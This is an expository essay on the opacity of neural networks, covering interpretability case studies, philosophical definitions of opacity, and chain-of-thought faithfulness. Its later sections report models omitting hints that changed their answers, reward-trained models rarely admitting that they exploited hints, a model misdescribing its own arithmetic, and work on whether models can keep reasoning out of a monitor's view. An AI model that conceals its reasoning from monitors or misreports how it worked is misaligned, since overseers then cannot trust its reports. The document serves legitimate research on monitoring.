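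Few explanations of a trained network are this complete, and the researchers could use it to follow the method as it developed. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on the rest. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the clocks, while its results on new sums hardly changed. Those results then improved suddenly, as a part of the training procedure that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers. The test results alone would not have shown that the method was developing until it was almost finished.

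Other networks learn the same task differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which some transformers used this clock method and others used one that researchers named "Pizza", which also arranges the numbers in a circle. Someone who knows the task and the type of network therefore still has to check which method a particular network learned. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derives by hand a set of weights that solves the task in an even simpler network. This is possible because the task, unlike most of what language models learn, has a tidy mathematical structure.

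### Adding 36 and 59

Schoolchildren add 36 and 59 by a written rule. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. The rule works for numbers of any length, and a teacher can check each step on the page.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum. Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, learned arithmetic from ordinary training data. The researchers used attribution graphs, simplified maps of the features that contributed to an output, and found that the model works along parallel paths.

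When the network adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path computes the last digit exactly. Features for the final 6 and the final 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The network combines the two results, and the token 95 gets the highest score because it is near 92 and ends in 5.

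The estimate can be a few units out without spoiling the answer, as it is here, but it can't be out by much. If the model simply took the nearest number with the right last digit, an estimate of 89 would give 85 instead of 95. Like a schoolchild, the model has memorised the sums of single digits. What the graph doesn't contain is a carried 1. The 9 in 95 comes from the estimate, whereas in the written rule it comes from 3 + 5 + 1. (If someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1.)

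Transformers trained only on addition can learn something closer to the method taught in school. *Clustering and Alignment* mentions a study in which such transformers split long sums into a separate stream for each digit.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for a 6 plus a 9 was also active in texts that hardly look like arithmetic. One was a list of scientific references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model used the feature to predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for a 9 plus a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature's label is right, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the text didn't indicate that a sum was needed. How the model detects that it should add the numbers is still unclear, and Lindsey and colleagues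 leave that question to future research.

A model must also avoid giving an intermediate result as its answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9. When other features indicate that there is more to calculate, the 4 + 5 features also supply the 9 to the next step, and the model writes 27.

The written rule, the clocks and the parallel paths differ most in how much they let someone predict. Anyone who knows the carrying rule can work out the answer a program following it will give for any two numbers, however long. The account of the clocks covers every sum the small network can do. The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku explains how the model gets this sum right, but doesn't show which sums it would get wrong. It is also less exact, because the features come from a second, more readable model that only approximates the original.

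### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet. Because a language model writes one token at a time, they expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The first line was about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether these features affected that line, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model then wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they added it at the line break.

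The researchers repeated the experiment on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green". In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the chosen word, even when it didn't rhyme. After a first line that ended in "Claude", for example, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". The features strongly influence how a line ends, but the intervention was forceful enough to override the rhyme. A model's normal plans may have to compete with other influences.

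The planned word affected the middle of the line too. The "rabbit" features helped to make "like" more probable, since a comparison is a natural way to lead up to "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues describe this as working backwards from a goal and note that it is sometimes called backward chaining, which is also the name for MYCIN's procedure. But MYCIN entered each goal in its history tree, where a doctor could ask about it. The model's goal was a pattern of activations at a line break, and the researchers found it only by tracing the word "rabbit" back to its causes, because examining the step that produced the word would not have been enough.

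These results show that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, but they are weaker evidence of how often. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the features. They estimated that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases where it worked, and they say even those accounts capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

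### Removing noise from an image

Many image generators use a different procedure called diffusion. To prepare the training examples, a program shrinks the pixel values of photographs towards zero and adds random noise, in amounts ranging from a little to enough that nothing of the photograph remains. The network learns to estimate how to change a noisy image to make it more like a real one. To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

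A network that learned this task perfectly would only reproduce its training images, yet real networks produce new ones. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) set out to explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

The reason is easiest to see with images of a single pixel. Suppose there are two training images, white (1) and black (−1). At some point in the process, the shrinking has reduced these values to 0.71 and −0.71, the noise has a variance of 0.5, and the current pixel is at 0.3. A perfect network would in effect calculate how likely it is that each training image was the source of this pixel. Each image gets a weight of

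exp(−distance² / (2 × variance))

divided by the total for all the images, which is softmax again. White is 0.41 away and black is 1.01 away, so their weights are 0.70 and 0.30. The next step therefore moves the pixel towards white. That increases the weight on white, which makes the following step favour white even more, until the pixel is completely white. With full-sized photographs, the same feedback pulls the whole image towards one photograph in the training set.

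Real generators produce new images, so they must be imperfect in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which change each pixel based only on the pixels around it and apply the same calculation everywhere in the image. They worked out mathematically what the best possible network with these two limits would do. In such a network, each small patch of the image moves towards the training patch it most resembles, regardless of distant patches. The finished image is a mosaic of patches that can come from different training images and from different places in them.

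A perfect network trained on two images, one all black and one all white, could produce only those two. A network trained on the same images that works on patches of three by three pixels could produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, which allows a huge number of patterns.

This theory contains no trained weights. Kamb and Ganguli calculated each image directly from the training photographs, the starting noise and the patch size, which they set by measuring trained networks. They gave real networks the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel, using four standard collections of small images. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, was between about 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the collection and the type of network. For one type of network trained on faces, the version of the theory that matched best kept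 patches in their original place in the picture. This makes sense because eyes and mouths were in similar places in most of the training images.

The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs. The networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and the theory predicted three legs in the same images. In the later steps, each pixel responds only to an area less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

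Kamb and Ganguli reached this explanation by deriving the networks' outputs from two stated principles, without having to label any neurons. That is closer to the way people understand a rule-based system than most research on trained networks gets. It was possible because the limits that mattered came from the networks' design rather than from anything particular they had learned.

Attention removes one of those limits, because it connects distant parts of an image. On a network with attention layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 that the researchers got by assuming that the network only reproduces training images. The network often seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the mosaic that the theory predicted. The theory doesn't explain how attention does this, nor does it yet cover the more complex image generators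 that rely on attention.

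## Why seeing every number does not explain the behaviour

The Anthropic researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku could read every weight and record every activation, but most of what the model did remained unexplained.

Keller and Eisenmann describe what is missing using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying the brain. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementational level is the physical machinery that carries it out. Engineers understand a language model's machinery down to the logic gates, wrote the software that multiplies its tables of numbers, and chose the training objective. But they don't know the procedure that a particular set of weights carries out on a particular prompt. The rotations in the small network that adds on clock faces are an example of such a procedure.

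### Four definitions of opacity

Philosophers and computer scientists have defined opacity in several ways. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, still list clarifying what interpretability means as a task for philosophers. Four well-known definitions of opacity lead to different conclusions about MYCIN and about a language model.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that matters for judging its results. He calls it essentially opaque if no being of that kind could ever know all of this. The 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers is arguably essentially opaque to humans, since nobody lives long enough to read it. A doctor using MYCIN could call up every rule behind a conclusion, but not the medical reasons for trusting those rules. With a language model, it is hard to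 say which elements matter. They might be the individual numbers, which are too many for anyone to know, or features and steps of reasoning, which nobody has completely listed.

Jenna Burrell defines opacity by its causes. A company may keep a program secret, a reader may lack the technical skill to follow it, or the program may work at a scale too large for even skilled readers to follow. MYCIN had 500 rules, which a person could read, and its English translations did much to remove the skill barrier for doctors. The K2-Horizon team published its models, and many engineers have the technical skill, but the models are still too large for them to follow. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished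 reviewing it.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton asks whether a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, whether each part has a meaning the person can state, and whether the person understands the learning procedure. A person could easily work through the shop's one-line rule for spotting complaints and, with patience, a MYCIN consultation. But the largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23 billion parameters per token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 700 years for each token. Every MYCIN rule also had a stated meaning, while the best labels for neurons describe their main function and can miss a rare one.

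Lipton's question about learning hardly applies to MYCIN, whose rules came from interviews. For networks, the answer depends on what "understands" means. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training procedure transparent and notes that beginners often have to program backpropagation as an exercise. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* argues that people do not understand how a network has learned, and suggests that the way training searches for good weights may be the cause. These claims are compatible, because a student can calculate one update without knowing why tens of thousands of updates ended at these weights rather than at others that would have worked as well.

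Kathleen Creel, also a philosopher, distinguishes the transparency of an algorithm from that of the code that carries it out and that of a particular run. In MYCIN, the algorithm was backward chaining with its rules, the code was the LISP program, and the history tree was the record of a run. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* argues that a trained network is opaque at the level of the algorithm and therefore at the level of the code, since nobody can show how code carries out an algorithm they can't state. A language model is most transparent at the level of the particular run, because the program can save every activation and the random draw that picked each token. But this record contains multiplications, whereas MYCIN's history tree contained goals and rules.

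No expert can supply a language model's procedure the way one could supply the medical reasons missing from MYCIN's rules, because nobody had that procedure in mind when the model was trained.

### Is the obstacle practical, or one of principle?

Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in practice if people could understand it but some lack the means, and opaque in principle if no human could understand it. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, and for neural networks they cite Raleigh and Knoks (2025) in support. One of their main reasons is that training determines part of the program without anyone overseeing it or even knowing which parts came from people and which from the data.

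This reason seems too weak for the conclusion. It shows that nobody knows the procedure when training ends, but not that nobody could find it out. No one oversaw the clocks as they formed, and Nanda and colleagues later worked them out in detail. Wood and Rebera also include systems whose underlying mathematics people may not "yet" know, but people could learn it later.

A rival view is that neural networks are opaque only because they are large. The toy complaints network has continuous numbers, a cut-off and hidden neurons, all of which people have suspected of causing opacity, yet anyone can work through it on paper. No one could follow a version of MYCIN with a million rules. If size is the only cause, opacity is a practical problem and is not specific to neural networks.

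*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) discusses a distinction by the philosopher John Zerilli that raises a difficulty for this view. A random forest is a model made of many decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions. People can read any branch, even though the whole is too big to grasp. The million-rule MYCIN would be like that, but a network's individual weights don't mean anything on their own. Someone who blames size could answer that a hidden neuron is hard to read only because it depends on so many other numbers, which is still a matter of size. This answer works for the toy network, but it would work for a language model only if the model's parts would make sense to a reader with unlimited patience.

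Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that looks for causal explanations inside networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it can succeed because networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The clock network fits this description well.

Other networks may contain explanations that are correct but very long. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to reproduce a smooth landscape with a central peak, ripples and a crater. The landscape has a short formula made of two cosines and two exponentials. Each neuron's output was cut off at zero, so the network could only approximate the curves by joining flat patches, as a mirror ball approximates a sphere. Someone who read the network perfectly would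 find these patches rather than the formula. Freeborn argues that what networks learn often doesn't match the natural variables of the subject, and that their ability is spread over many fragments that each work locally.

If Freeborn's argument also holds for language models, some of their behaviour may have no faithful explanation short enough for a person to follow. Such behaviour would be opaque in principle, at least to humans. This is still a hypothesis, and Freeborn mostly sets language models aside because they raise further questions.

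Wood and Rebera also note that what counts as an explanation depends on the user and the task. Some philosophers base their account on this idea, holding that a model is transparent or opaque only for a particular purpose. This view has considerable merit. Kamb and Ganguli could explain three-legged trousers without reading any weights, so the image generators were transparent enough for that question. But a hospital that worries about patterns like the one for asthma wants to know about the patterns nobody has thought of, and naming a purpose doesn't help it find them.

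### Brains are opaque too

MYCIN's experts often couldn't justify the rules they followed, but hospitals took their advice without first having anyone trace their neurons. Schoeman (2025), in *Epistemic opacity*, concludes that people struggle to understand modern networks in much the same way as they struggle to understand brains. On this view, opacity may be a normal feature of complex systems and not a problem.

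Networks are much easier to study than brains in one respect. A researcher can record everything a network computes, run it again on the same input, and change a single neuron to see what happens, which nobody can do with a human brain.

But people usually judge one another by relying on a shared background rather than by looking inside each other's heads. A doctor has the same senses as the patient and grew up among the same kinds of objects, so the patient can ask a few questions and learn a lot about what the doctor will do in other situations. The patient may learn much less by asking a machine the same questions.

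Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychology test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what that person believes is in the bag. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could pass tests like this. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model still answered "chocolate". Few people would think to give a child the second test after the child had passed the first.

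Later researchers found that many such errors went away when the prompt stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. The model may therefore have failed to make that inference, rather than failed to reason about beliefs. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may well pass both versions of the test. The case still shows that an ordinary test can depend on knowledge that people assume others have.

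The reply from shared background has limits, because language models learn from human writing and so pick up a good deal of that background, though nobody can say in advance how much. Schoeman's comparison shows that opacity alone is a poor reason to reject a system, since the same reasoning would rule out doctors, but it gives no reason to trust a network as much as people trust doctors.

### The search for the smallest circuit

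Suppose researchers want to find the smallest circuit that produces some behaviour in a network. They can't check every possibility, even in a small network. A network with 200 parts has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations of parts, a number with 61 digits.

A problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be easy if there is a shortcut. In a 2025 paper, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether there is a shortcut for finding circuits. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites their results, with related ones by Bassan and colleagues, as proof that generating explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is intractable for most non-trivial models.

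"Intractable" here means roughly that no procedure can handle every possible network in a time that stays manageable as the networks grow, assuming, as is widely believed, that P does not equal NP. Such a result concerns the worst cases, so particular cases may still be solvable. The SAT solver that Heule and colleagues used finished in two days on a type of problem that is hard in the same sense. Arora and colleagues likewise found small circuits in a large model for choosing a verb form.

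Researchers generally can't expect a fast search to guarantee that no smaller circuit exists. This matters if they want to say that a behaviour needs a certain part of the network, because a smaller circuit elsewhere might produce the behaviour without that part. Weaker guarantees may still be possible, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The hardness results concern how much computation it takes to find a good explanation, and leave open whether one exists. They therefore support the view that opacity is a practical problem, though practical problems of this kind may never go away.

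### Several explanations for one network

Finding an explanation that fits doesn't rule out others. A network small enough to check by hand computes "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The weights are invented for the illustration:

P = a + b

Q = a + b − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

score = 3 × P − 4 × Q

A score above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | P | Q | Score |
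|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One inspector takes P to mean "at least one input is on" when it is above 0.5, and Q to mean "both inputs are on" when it is above 1. Another takes P to mean "both inputs are on" when it is above 1.5, and Q to mean "at least one input is on" when it is above 0.25. Both readings fit every activation in the table, and under both the network computes "at least one, but not both".

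An experiment can decide between the two readings. With one input on, P is 1 and Q is 0.5. We then replace P's value with 2, the value it has when both inputs are on. If the first inspector is right, nothing important has changed and the output should stay at 1. If the second is right, P now indicates that both inputs are on, so the output should drop to 0. The score becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which counts as 1, so the result supports the first inspector's reading.

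Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether methods like these always produce a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, small enough that they could try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. Each could be read as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

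The researchers also worked in the other direction. They started from a logical formula and looked for neurons that behaved like its steps when they swapped activations, as in the experiment on P. They tried only two of the 56 formulas for XOR of the permitted depth, but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

The problem got worse when the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations from the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

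These networks are tiny and do very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. This hints that the problem might be smaller in language models, which perform far more tasks, but nobody can count the explanations in a network of that size to check.

The experiments prove that a perfect score on these tests is not enough to single out one explanation, but not that all 45,543 explanations are equally good. Méloux and colleagues judged a circuit by its answers when it ran alone. Arora and colleagues' reverse test, which removes the circuit from the full network, might reject many of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues mention a stricter standard of this kind as one way forward. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason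 to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

If two different accounts of a network both let people predict and control it, either may be good enough. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The difference matters more to an inspector who needs to know whether a network used a particular piece of information, because one account may include that step and the other leave it out.

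### What testing can and cannot settle

Testing what a network does, as the evaluation of MYCIN did with its prescriptions, would be simpler than examining its insides, but any such test of a language model covers only a tiny sample of possible prompts. K2-Horizon has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, which allows about 10⁵⁴ different prompts of just ten tokens, and most real prompts are longer.

Testers don't need to try every prompt if the network treats similar prompts similarly, and it often does. But which prompts it treats as similar depends on its internal procedure. GPT-3.5, for example, apparently treated a transparent bag with a label as similar to an opaque one.

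If a task is small enough, a network can be tested on every possible question, but its answers still don't reveal the procedure it uses. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59, a task with only 3,481 possible questions. Some of these networks used the clock method and others used the pizza method.

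On an ordinary clock face, the pizza method marks the two numbers on the rim and finds the point midway between the marks. For 9 and 5, this point lies in the direction of 7. The method then doubles the angle of that point, which takes 7 to 14, or two o'clock, the right answer. The clock method instead adds the angles of the two numbers.

The pizza method has a weakness. The marks for 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the face, so the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The marks for 7 and 1 have the same midpoint but a different sum. In general, the score for the right answer is the midpoint's distance from the centre:

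| Sum | Clock's score for "2" | Pizza's score for "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

Which method a network learned depended on details of its design. The clock method requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which neurons with a cut-off at zero can easily compute. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, while those with fixed attention tended to learn the pizza method. The learned method changed abruptly as the researchers varied the attention's strength or the network's width. Some networks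 ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and a few used methods that involved no circle.

A tester who saw only the final answers of two successful networks could not tell which method each one used, but the difference would matter to anyone who altered the networks. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and it got every question wrong for certain gaps between the two numbers. A clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the gap. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network 100%.

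Testers learn more when they can see the scores for all possible answers as well as the answer chosen. The score for the right answer depends on the gap between the input numbers in a pizza network but not in a clock network. On single circles of one pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. But the researchers knew to compare these formulas only because they already had two candidate procedures in mind, and nobody has a candidate procedure for most of what a language model does.

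*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that clock and pizza networks carry out the same method at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves a single answer. In one group from a pizza network, a neuron that responded strongly to some number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Whether the two networks work differently therefore depends on the level of description, since they share this abstract method but make different errors when someone removes a circle.

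In their original account of the pizza algorithm, Zhong and colleagues fed the block of neurons every possible input and established from the outputs that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the block as a black box, and tries to explain how the neurons do the doubling.

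## What a model's own account of its reasoning shows

Zhong and colleagues could tell the clock method from the pizza method only because they had both formulas to compare. Asking a language model how it reached an answer requires no such formulas, but its explanation may not match what it computed. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, although its circuit had combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

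This mismatch is unsurprising given how the model was trained. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying. Its own method of adding developed because training kept whatever weights made the right digits more probable, and nothing in training required that method to match the explanation.

A faithful explanation identifies what caused the output. When a doctor typed HOW, MYCIN displayed the rule that had run. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation was new text, which the network produced from the conversation the same way it produces any other text. Attention lets the network draw on activations from when it worked out the sum, so an accurate report is possible, but the design doesn't guarantee one.

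A chain of thought is more likely to be a trace of how the model reached its answer, because the model writes it before the answer and each token becomes part of its input. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have used the 1 from the text, and the written method might then have been the real one. It could also have ignored the text and used its estimate. Readers can't tell from the finished text alone which method the model used, so researchers change the input and observe how the reasoning and the answer change.

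### Hints in the question

Suppose a model picks B in a multiple-choice question about chemistry. A researcher asks again, adding only that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model picks C. If the program always takes the most probable token, chance plays no part, so the addition must have changed the answer. The model's chain of thought is faithful in this respect if it includes the professor's opinion as a reason, but not if it justifies C purely with chemistry, because it then omits what changed the answer.

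The score counts only the answers that the hint changed. If a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%. The other 60 answers are left out because the hint may have had no effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, or an answer that supposedly came from an authority, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers on a set of difficult tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned the cues.

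Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out these hints were longer than those that acknowledged them, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

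Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so models gained nothing by stating where it came from.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. The share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

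DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found for the same model. Part of the difference may come from how researchers mark the reasoning. A model might write "the professor says C, but I should check" and then find reasons for C, and it isn't obvious whether that acknowledges the hint's influence. When Young marked the same 10,276 cases with three automated methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a single percentage from such a test is a rough guide at best. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

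In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer misses much of the evidence of the hint's influence. Young suggests that the models recognise this influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the working.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In an experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A high acknowledgment rate for one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence about the rate for another. Even a model that acknowledged every planted hint would have named only one cause of each answer, the one the researchers already knew about.

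Researchers can also test a chain of thought by altering it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning missing, the answer probably didn't depend on the missing half. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

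### When a model has to write things down

A model can follow a hint that gives away the answer without writing out any steps, so its chain of thought may contain no trace of the hint. By contrast, someone multiplying two large numbers by hand writes down the intermediate results because the next step depends on them, and anyone can check them afterwards.

In 2025 the evaluation group METR replied to the hint studies on this basis in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Emmons and colleagues published related experiments the same year. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) reports that both teams chose tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning. The teams then tested whether models could still do well without their text revealing a particular behaviour to a monitor, a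 program that checks the reasoning for that behaviour. The models struggled, which is good evidence that their text contained reasoning they needed.

*Monitoring Monitorability* also supports this view. It reports that monitors that read the chain of thought do better than monitors that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, because they were checking whether the text mentioned one planted hint. A monitor needs only enough information to identify some aspect of the model's behaviour, and a long text can provide that even if it omits the hint.

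The reply seems right about hard tasks. It also means that a chain of thought is most useful when the model can't do the task without it, and a more capable model may not need to write out the steps that its predecessor did. An inspector therefore needs to know roughly how much a model can do between one written token and the next.

### Opaque serial depth

A transformer's design limits how much reasoning it can do without writing any of it down. Within one run, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, which the network reads on its next run. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded that a task that needs a long enough series of steps will force a model to put some of its reasoning into text.

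In March 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through readable text. They count steps rather than layers, because people disagree about what a layer is. Each step may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. Steps that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time and count as one.

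The toy complaints network shows how to count depth. To compute neuron A, the network multiplies the three inputs by their weights all at once, which takes one step. It then adds four numbers, including the fixed −0.8, in two steps, because adding them in pairs leaves two numbers and adding those leaves one. The cut-off at zero takes one more step, for a total of four. The network computes B at the same time, so B adds no steps. It then takes one step to multiply A and B by their weights and two steps to add the three numbers that make up the score. The depth is therefore 4 + 3 = 7.

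Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same for Google's Gemma 3 models, treating every token as readable text.

| Model | Depth at the longest permitted text | Extra steps each time the text doubles in length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 20 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Most of the extra parameters let it do more things at once rather than take more steps in a row. By writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can run a chain of steps up to about 1,000 times as long as it can for a single token, but the chain has to pass through the text 1,000 times.

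Each step is much smaller than a thought, since adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps. But 11,662 steps are still enough for a good deal of reasoning, as the model can do both the two-digit sum and the choice of a rhyme between one token and the next. The figures are upper limits, because the same calculation might be arranged to take fewer steps, and a model may not use all the depth it has.

An inspector can't use the theory behind the measure to determine which of today's tasks a particular model must write out. Under widely believed conjectures, a computer working step by step can efficiently solve some problems, including some kinds of planning, that no low-depth circuit can solve. But those results describe what happens as problems grow without limit.

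Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to count tokens as readable because models learn to use words by imitating people, so the words in a chain of thought should mean roughly what they normally mean. Training that rewards a model for solving hard problems influences its word choice differently, and the researchers warn that the text may become less readable if developers use much more of this training. They also point out that a readable token shows only one point in the computation. If a model writes "15", a reader learns an intermediate result but not how the network got it, whereas MYCIN's history tree also gave the rule.

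A different design could remove the limit. Some researchers have proposed networks that feed their final activations back in as input, without choosing a token. A thousand rounds of this would form one unreadable stretch of computation, about a thousand times as deep as a single run. The AI safety group Redwood Research uses a version of the measure with more exact rules about what counts as readable text. It found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. Its estimates for designs that feed activations back are far higher, even for fairly small networks. Ordinary growth in network size adds little depth by comparison. In the group's rough formula, doubling the number of activations in each layer adds only four steps per layer.

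### Counting to 100 before answering

Opaque serial depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but not how much it can do at once. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) exploits this difference. The researchers gave 13 models arithmetic problems and told them to answer immediately, without any reasoning. In some runs, they inserted a sequence of "filler" tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The sequence was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them.

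Some models did noticeably better with the filler, by up to 13 percentage points according to the paper. The table gives results for six of the models when the filler was counting to 100. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and the other was to work out an expression with five to seven operations.

| Model | Expressions, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
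|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
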